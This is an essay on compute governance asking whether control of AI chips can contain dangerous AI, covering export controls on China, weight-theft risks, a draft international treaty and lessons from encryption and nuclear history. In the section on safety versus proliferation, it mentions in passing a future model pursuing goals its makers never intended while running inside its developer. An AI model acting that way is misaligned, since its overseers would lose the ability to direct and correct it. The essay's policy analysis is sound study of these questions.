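# Can Physical Control of Chips Keep AI Safe or Stop Its Spread?

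## Chips, models and methods: what can be guarded, and why

Compute governance is the attempt to influence who builds artificial intelligence, and how, by controlling the hardware it runs on. (Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips able to do it.) The best-known example dates from October 2022, when the United States barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. The approach focuses on chips because they are physical objects that their owner can count, lock up or refuse to sell. Trained AI models and the methods for making them are harder to control because they are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. How far can control of chips make up for weak control of models and methods?

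Locks and guards are a good way to protect large AI machines from theft. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, sells the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 connected processors. The server maker GIGABYTE lists its version as 2.3 metres high in *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The rack weighs close to two tons, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* provide cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. A thief would need lifting gear, a truck and somewhere with industrial power and liquid cooling to run it, and the owner would notice by morning that it was gone.

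A model's file holds its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The largest set published by late July 2026 was that of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It takes up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would cross a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, takes up 28.8 GiB, or about 31 gigabytes, in the 8-bit form listed in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Both are free to download, but they show roughly how much data a thief would have to copy to steal a secret model. To prevent that, the owner has to watch every network link, every port and every employee with access, and a single lapse is enough for a copy to get out. Copying also leaves the original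 in place, so nothing is visibly missing. Size helps the owner a little, because copying is easier to notice when files run to terabytes, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND, points out.

But someone who steals the weights still needs hardware to run them, and the case for controlling chips starts from that fact. Northflank, a cloud-hosting firm, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for running Kimi K3 as a public service, which is most of a rack.

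### Making a model and running it

To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task.

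*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training an advanced model takes tens of thousands. Yet most AI compute goes to running models, known as inference, because millions of people use them at once. The paper cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud arm that put inference's share at 80 or 90 per cent. A shortage of chips therefore limits both who can train a leading model and how many copies its owner can run.

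There is more than one thing to steal, and the differences matter for what chips can do about it.

Weights are the finished product of training, and RAND listed only two other things that a thief would need to use them. The first is compute for inference, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with the $78 million that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost. The second is the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. It is small enough for a departing engineer to remember, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

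Source code is the text of the programs that define a model's architecture and train it. A thief who stole the code but not the weights would still have to pay for a training run.

Know-how is harder to locate than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, trace it to developers' hard drives, internal documents, messages and the memories of staff. Participants in their workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief makes from then on, whereas stolen weights provide one usable model. But the method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. If that is right, chip controls should compensate better for leaked know-how than for leaked weights,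 since using the know-how may take a training cluster and using the weights takes a few dozen processors.

Most users of AI have none of these things. They send questions over the internet to a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, and get answers back. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model can cut a customer off but can't recall the answers it has already sent, and a competitor may train its own model on them, which is called distillation. With remote access, the customer instead rents chips in another country over the internet and runs its own programs on them.

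### Two tests from economics

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is both rivalrous and excludable, while a published theorem is neither.

| Item | Rivalrous? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes: a chip busy with one job cannot do another | Yes: the holder can disconnect it |
| Secret weights | No | Yes, until somebody copies them out |
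| Published weights | No | No |
| Source code | No | Yes, until it leaks; many engineers need access to it |
| Know-how | No | Weakly: it travels in conversation and with staff who change jobs |
| Training data | No | Partly: much of it comes from public websites |
| Use over the internet | Yes: every answer takes up chip time | Yes: the developer can close the account |

Once a model's weights become public, they cannot be made secret again. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Stealing a chip moves one chip from its owner to the thief, whereas a stolen weights file can be copied for everyone who has the hardware to run it.

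### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make compute a good handle for policy.

Compute is detectable, because large clusters need a lot of power. They calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which requires a large building and a power contract. Compute is excludable, in the sense just given. It is also quantifiable, because chips have published specifications that anyone can add up. US export rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000. By Nvidia's own figures, one Rubin processor scores about 140,000, so the rack described above amounts to more than 600 H100-equivalents, meaning it supplies as much compute as that many H100s.

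The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the large majority of advanced AI chips. Nvidia has over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs (chips first developed for graphics and now used for AI). Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business that rents out these GPUs.

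Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate trained models "low" for detectability and quantifiability, "medium" for excludability and "high" for concentration, presumably because so few organisations work at the frontier. The "high" rating for concentration can apply only as long as the models stay closed.

These properties belong to compute in bulk. A satellite won't detect a single processor in an office, and Sastry and colleagues concede that even a large data centre, once found, gives no outward sign of which models it holds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists nearly the same properties but adds one at the top, that compute is *necessary*. This addition matters because counting chips does not help against a dangerous model that needs little compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and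 colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

### Withholding, guarding and building in rules

"Physical security of hardware" can refer to any of three policies, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

A government can withhold chips, mainly through export controls, which are laws that require a licence before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign place or person. Withholding chips limits the buyer's compute but does not protect the files of the seller's own laboratories.

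A company can guard the buildings that hold its models. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from password-guessing through bribery to armed break-in and military takeover. Most of them don't involve forced entry. RAND also graded defences on a five-level scale, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down what the top level would require of a data centre defending against the most capable states. A guarded building protects only the copies inside it, and laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their developers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Rival states could also build and guard a data centre jointly, so that each could check on the other's sensitive work there. This is one of the options on the UN board's list.

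Manufacturers can also build rules into the chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports or limits its use, so the rule still applies after the sale. Experts disagree about how feasible this is between states. The UN board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes existing policy proposals for assuming feasibility without demonstrating it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that whoever controls these mechanisms could use them to spy on legitimate research or to deny computing power to a commercial competitor.

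### What the control is for, and against whom

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states, firms or groups that did not have it. Safety here means that a model does no serious unintended harm in the hands of its lawful developer or user. People who favour chip controls often want both, but achieving one may do nothing for the other. A perfect embargo would not change how safe the models at home are. If a thief steals the weights of a model trained to behave well, a little cheap retraining can undo much of that training. Export law also does nothing about a risk raised by Sastry and colleagues, that a future model might pursue goals its makers never intended while still running only inside the company that built it.

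What can be guarded also depends on the actor. A rival state is the most capable thief because it has money, spies and possibly its own chip industry. Guarding a building against it is extremely hard. But to compete at the frontier, it needs tens of thousands of chips, and a supplier can refuse orders that large.

A company is easier to regulate. It has assets to lose, it mostly buys or rents its chips openly, and a regulator can attach conditions to the licence or the rental contract. The safety goal also matters most for companies, because lawful companies train most of the leading models.

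A small group of criminals or terrorists could not train a frontier model even without export controls, but it could run one that somebody else has trained if the weights are available. A single Rubin processor has enough memory to hold nine copies of the 8-bit Qwen model. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance will do less about small deployments, especially where weights are easy to get, and they would exclude small-scale compute from the controls altogether. Most of the protection against such a group therefore has to come from keeping dangerous weights secret.

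Three positions run through the debate.

The first claim is that controlling chips can contain dangerous AI. On this view, the most capable models need so much hardware, from so few suppliers, that whoever controls the supply can decide who builds and runs them, even if the ideas behind them leak.

The second is that it cannot, because weights and methods will get out and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability) keeps improving, until the chips people already own are enough.

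The third is that it lengthens the lag between the first model to reach a capability and the first rival or open-weight model to match it. The value of the controls therefore depends on how long the lag is and what people do with that time.

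## The case that controlling chips can contain dangerous AI

People who believe that chip controls can contain dangerous AI disagree about whom to contain. Some want the United States and its allies to keep chips from China. Others want nearly every country, the United States included, to put its chips under inspection. Both camps start from the same argument:

1. The most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
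2. Only a few companies can make the chips that supply it.
3. Governments can track those chips and withhold them.
4. So whoever controls the chips decides who can build the most capable models.

The first premise has held up well so far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its score on standard tests. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Talent, data and algorithms also matter, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls each of them "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient".

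The second premise rests on the narrow supply chain described earlier. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is another bottleneck. Two or three companies dominate that market, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). China also makes AI chips, but Chhabra, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that perhaps a hundred times as many were made (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

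The third premise doesn't require perfect enforcement. Amodei argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Large data centres are also easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find one with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

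The conclusion applies only to building a model. It doesn't cover people who steal or download a finished one, so the argument for containment needs a further premise, that people who can't build a dangerous model can't obtain one either.

### Keeping chips from China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with results similar to those of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Amodei thought the release made US export controls more important, although they seemed pointless if a company subject to them could build such a model so cheaply.

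His argument starts from the falling cost of AI. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If somebody then finds a method that doubles what each dollar buys, the 40 per cent model costs $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements were cutting costs about fourfold a year. But smarter models are worth so much to companies that they spend as much as before, or more, to train better ones. So demand for chips keeps rising even as the cost of any given level of capability falls.

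V3 fits that trend. Amodei judged it close to American models seven to ten months older. A year of ordinary progress would have cut the cost of matching those models about fourfold. V3 was also somewhat worse, by perhaps a factor of two in compute, so a training cost eight times lower would have been normal. R1 was cheap for a different reason. DeepSeek made it by adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to V3, and every company was still spending so little on this kind of training that an extra million dollars brought large gains. Amodei expected such cheap gains to end once the leading companies were spending billions on it.

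DeepSeek also reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei put that within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had. In his view, the controls were meant to stop the next purchase, of millions of chips, rather than one of this size.

A cheap, good Chinese model would strengthen the case for controls because greater efficiency makes each chip more useful. If a new method doubles what a chip can do, each chip that reaches China is twice as valuable there. DeepSeek had also shown that China's engineers could compete, which left chips as their main constraint. If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar" world in which it could turn powerful AI to military use faster than the United States. If it doesn't, he expects that only the United States and its allies will have such models for a time, and since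 AI can help to build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one.

This is a good argument that chip controls can preserve a lead over a rival, but a weaker one that they can contain dangerous AI, as Amodei's own illustrative figures show. Suppose that methods become ten times as efficient and both sides adopt them. The side with $100 million to spend is still ahead of the side with $10 million, but the poorer side now solves 60 per cent of the tasks, as the richer side did before. The controls still keep China behind, but they only delay the point at which someone untrustworthy reaches the 60 per cent level.

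Amodei answers that the next few years will decide the matter. He told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast *ChinaTalk*, that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls chips and chip-making tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and says China will lag in making them for several years, including the critical period.

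In May 2026 Anthropic turned the same case into two imagined versions of 2028. In one, the US government has cut off smuggled chips, closed loopholes on chip-making equipment, blocked the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing like the best of them until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has left these routes open, and Chinese models trail by a few months. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries on older chips, offering models that are slightly worse and much cheaper. (The United States has since moved on one of these routes: National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule of November 2026 that extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely.)

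A common objection is that scarcity will push Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that a chip shortage also slows the search for those methods, because researchers need compute to run experiments. That is plausible, and it would explain why a lead in compute could grow. But even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets equivalent models a year or two later, which is far from containing them. Anthropic also calls for measures against distillation, which would be unnecessary if withholding chips were enough.

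Anthropic has a financial interest in a crackdown on distillation, which would directly protect its products. It sells access to closed models, and Chinese developers compete with it on price. Chhabra's testimony describes it as the fourth-most valuable private company in the world. But Anthropic also has a competing financial interest, because Nvidia, one of its major investors, wants to sell chips to China. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted this when it reported Amodei's comparison of such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

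### Guarding chips like uranium

In a joint paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang urge states to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and when the paper came out Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data and software to AI developers and the US military. The paper also recommends that states adopt AI weapons and make more chips at home, so its advice isn't disinterested.

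Under their scheme, anyone selling a high-end AI chip would need a licence that names the chip, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, also using tamper-evident cameras and perhaps location checks built into the chips. They would also supervise the disposal of broken or obsolete chips so nobody could secretly resell them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. China would be a partner, guarding its chips for its own sake, much as Russia accepted American help in securing its uranium after the Soviet collapse. To restrain the great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage. They expect any state that comes close to dominating the others through AI to face cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, missile strikes. They think a treaty to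 halt development would be "toothless" because nobody could verify it.

One weakness of the comparison with uranium is that the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, whereas physics fixes the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. A terrorist group running someone else's model would also need so few chips that inspectors would struggle to find them, by Scher and colleagues' estimates. Besides chip controls, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models' weights from terrorists and insiders, though they consider it implausible to keep the weights from a superpower. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

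### Putting everyone's chips under a treaty

The most demanding version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that sells no AI. Its leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work there, would stop all countries from building it until they could do so safely, potentially for decades. It sets these limits:

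| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| New training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared site, under monitoring |

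The draft's upper limit on training compute is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using those models and bans only heavy retraining.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. Members would have 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared sites. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to its installation, and members would normally not sell them to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project by other means.

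The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based on how quickly a cluster of that size can compute. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could not practically break the main ban. The retraining limit is easier to break because the cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals owned that many, but two of Nvidia's newer Rubin processors exceed the 16-H100 limit.

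Better algorithms are the bigger problem, and they are why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would produce what 10²⁴ produces now, and the small cluster could finish it in 81 days. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut it by a factor of seven. The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites and on more efficient AI chips, and would ban some of it outright. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but see no way to do without it. They think it could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people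 have the necessary skills, and they point to US law on nuclear secrets as a precedent.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a gentler remedy, in which an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would lower the legal limit on compute as algorithms improved. This would work only for a while. At a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100 chips can perform that much computation in a week.

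Under the draft, inspectors would mainly police training, which they can recognise more easily than a forbidden use of inference, the running of existing models. That is enough only while no existing model can do much to advance AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that none obviously could. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that developers were increasingly using AI to speed up the development of new models, so the inspectors' job may already be harder than the draft assumes.

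### What each version has to assume

| | Keep China behind | Keep chips from terrorists and pariah states | Halt superintelligence everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The United States and the allies that make chips and tools | The great powers, each guarding its own chips | Nearly every country |
| How many chips may escape | Tens of thousands | Very few, if a small group can run a dangerous model | No unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
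| How long it must work | Until about 2030 | Until societies have better defences | Potentially decades |
| Limits on research | None | Secrecy for sensitive ideas | Bans on some AI and chip research |

Denying chips to China requires the first three premises to hold only roughly, and only for a few years, while the treaty requires them to hold almost without exception and governments to stop researchers from undermining the first. Amodei doubts that rival powers would accept anything like the treaty without far stronger evidence of danger. He told Schneider that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist yet.

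Whether chip control can contain dangerous AI then depends on several questions of fact:

- How much compute does a dangerous capability need, and how fast is that amount falling?
- How soon could China, or anyone else outside the controls, make enough good chips of its own?
- How many chips get past the controls, and how many would be enough?
- Can someone who cannot build a dangerous model get one by theft, download or distillation, or train one on rented chips?
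- Can an inspector, or the chip itself, tell what the chip is doing?
- Can governments stop the research that makes compute go further, or keep its results secret?
- Does keeping chips from others make a model any safer in the hands of the company that built it?

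## The case that software cannot be secured like physical goods

The case for containment assumes that people who can't build a dangerous model can't get hold of one either. Many writers on AI policy think this is hopeless, because a trained model is a file and anyone who reaches a file can copy it. Their argument runs:

1. Copying information costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.
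2. A single leak is enough, and nobody can recall it.
3. Whoever holds a copy has the capability.
4. So control has to prevent every leak for as long as the capability is dangerous.
5. No institution can do that.

Files are easy to copy, but a thief has to reach a secret file first. Until then, the building, the network and the staff protect it, much as they would protect a crate of chips. The ease of copying matters mostly after the first copy gets out.

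Once someone else has a copy of a model, its owner has no remedy. Sebastian Mallaby, host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), gives the example of a large cyberattack in Mexico. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT until Anthropic and OpenAI found out and cut them off. If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model instead, nobody could have switched it off.

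Still, a leak to one thief spreads a model less widely than posting its weights online, which makes it available to everyone with the hardware to run it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the atomic bomb that the United States was about to test. The Soviet government had good reason to keep the description to itself, and it did. A state that stole a frontier model would probably do the same, because sharing the model would give away the advantage.

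How much a leak matters also depends on what the secrecy is for. An occasional leak may be tolerable if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, because a stolen model loses its value as the owner trains better ones. But if the aim is to keep terrorists from getting help with a pathogen, the stolen model stays just as dangerous until somebody builds a defence against what it can do.

The strength of this case depends heavily on how long the weights must stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing its best weights in any year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance of at least one leak is 23 per cent over one year and 92 per cent over ten. Relying on secrecy might then be reasonable for a year but would be a terrible bet for a decade, and each new company at the frontier raises the chance of a leak.

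Even some of the best-guarded secrets have gotten out. In 1979, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to print an article that guessed at how the hydrogen bomb works. The US Department of Energy went to court to stop it, but ultimately failed and confirmed some of the guesses in the process. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed 1956 report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first nuclear weapons. Officials had declassified the report by mistake.

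Some secrets do last, however. American weapons designers rely on computer programs of up to a million lines, which are files like any other, and no copy has surfaced in public, although a spy may have taken one undetected. The claim that no institution can keep a file secret is therefore too strong. But the sceptics need only the weaker claim that nobody should stake very much on a file staying secret for decades.

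Capabilities can also spread without leaks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. Others can then use these to build a similar model.

### The dispute over encryption

Opponents of controls on AI models often cite the American fight over encryption in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government put strong encryption on the same legal list of munitions as tanks and missiles, so anyone exporting it needed a licence, even as a program on a disk. Officials wanted to stop adversaries from hiding messages from American intelligence.

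In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary users strong encryption. It got onto the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann with exporting munitions without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996.

Meanwhile his supporters had found a loophole, because the controls covered software but not books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book, which anybody could legally mail overseas. When a new version came out in 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and turned them back into a working program. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code for RSA, a standard encryption method.

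Several people sued the government for treating code on paper differently from code on disk. The State Department had allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included pages of source code, but not a floppy disk with the same code on it. A federal judge upheld that decision in 1996. Daniel Bernstein sued to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court never took up the question.

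Businesses were also pushing for change. American companies could easily get export permission only for weak encryption, with 40-bit keys, so the browser maker Netscape sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, but in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days using his colleagues' idle computers. Foreign customers had little reason to buy software with such weak encryption.

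President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell strong encryption to most countries after a single review, and let anyone publish source code online as long as they notified the government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call the export controls on encryption a failure, and say the lesson usually drawn from them is that such controls work poorly on software that people can copy and share for almost nothing.

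The lesson is fair, but the controls did have some effect. For most of the decade, ordinary people outside the United States used the weak encryption that came with their software, while anyone who cared about secrecy could download PGP. The controls worked on people who weren't trying to get around them. That may have been useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read a lot of ordinary traffic. It would be much less useful against terrorists looking for a dangerous model, because they would be trying to get around the controls.

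### How a model differs from an encryption program

A model is a far more awkward thing to smuggle than PGP. At 3,000 bytes to a page, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill more than 500 million pages. Nobody can read them, either, and Bernstein won because programmers read source code. A court might not treat a list of 2.8 trillion numbers as speech. (Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and was Mallaby's guest, still expects free-speech problems for any law against open models.)

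Any home computer could run PGP, whereas a public service based on Kimi K3 needs most of a rack of Nvidia's newest processors. One programmer could write PGP because the mathematics had been in print since the 1970s, so the government was trying to withhold something that any good university library already had. A frontier model, by contrast, requires a training run that few organisations can afford, and its weights start out secret.

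These differences help the owner a good deal while the weights are secret. Once the weights are public, their size hardly matters because people can download them slowly, and someone else has already paid for the training. The only remaining obstacle is the need for chips, which can be slight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of many models on consumer hardware.

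The US government has already tried to control the export of model weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a January 2025 rule required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The rule covered only closed models, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights, much as Zimmermann's supporters avoided export controls by printing a book.

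### Are chips the fissile material of AI?

People who want to control chips can fairly reply that nuclear secrets leaked too. As early as 1946 a high-school physics teacher reportedly worked out the size of an atomic bomb from a published government report. Students at Princeton and MIT have since drafted roughly workable designs from unclassified documents, and by the late 1980s enough was public for an illustrated coffee-table book to discuss the hydrogen bomb in detail. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The designs are no use without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. If chips play the same part in AI, software leaks may not matter much.

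Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear comparison in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that even with a physical bottleneck, nuclear non-proliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, because the core techniques are well known and other states can match the leading models within months.

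Their conclusion seems too quick, since chips plainly are a physical bottleneck of some kind. But they are a worse one than uranium.

AI chips are harder to track than nuclear material, partly because there are so many of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as enough for a bomb, and its inspectors look for losses on that scale at a limited number of nuclear sites. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year to companies that mostly want them for harmless work.

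Uranium also has civilian uses, but they are easier to separate from military ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent. No quantity of that fuel will make a bomb, so a government can sell it fairly freely and watch for further enrichment. Enough weak chips, however, can do the work of better ones. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese company Huawei, told Mallaby that a data centre could compensate for inferior chips in this way. McGuire agreed with the principle but doubted that Huawei could make enough. A chip used to model proteins for a drug company can also do so for a weapons programme without any conversion.

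Unlike a bomb, AI has no known minimum requirement for its key input, which is compute. Bomb designers can get more from the same material, and MacKenzie quotes an American designer who credited one technique, injecting fusion gas into the exploding core, with most of a hundredfold gain in efficiency since 1945. But these gains came slowly, from test explosions at secret laboratories, and a chain reaction still needs some minimum of material. Some military uses of AI need very little compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe Ukrainian forces running small task-specific models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a device about 14 times less powerful than the H200 chips that export rules restrict. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Neither case involves mass-casualty weapons or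 anything close to a frontier model, so they don't show that the worst dangers need little compute, but they do show that a limit on compute can't separate military AI from other AI.

I think few would dispute that the biggest difference is that a model can be copied. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but a model needs a large cluster only once, for training, and after that each copy needs only the chips to run it. If inspectors miss enough uranium for one bomb, the result is one more bomb, whereas missing one training run may result in as many copies of the model as there is hardware to run them.

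Chips are easier to control than uranium or plutonium in one respect, because they go out of date. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, while a data centre's processors are obsolete in a few. Anyone who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new chips, so a government that misses one shipment can still stop later ones.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Building a nuclear bomb takes knowledge as well as uranium. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people hold it but it isn't captured in words, equations or diagrams. If the designers stopped work and died without training successors, later builders would have to reinvent nuclear weapons to some extent, even if they had the documents. If the same is true of AI, a leaked file might be less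 useful than it looks.

The physicists at Los Alamos had much more to learn than they expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was to direct the laboratory, thought that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan was for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had assumed that the military could supply a gun to fire two pieces of uranium together, but no existing gun was suitable, so they had to design one. Plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples, which ruled out the gun for plutonium. They then had to learn to crush a ball of the metal evenly with explosives, which meant moulding the charges without cracks or bubbles and firing them at almost the same instant.

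Later builders still had to do this work, even when they had documents. The Soviet Union was only copying the bomb that Fuchs had described, but it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb*. Iran had everything it needed to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of them flew apart. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) explains that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and the traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

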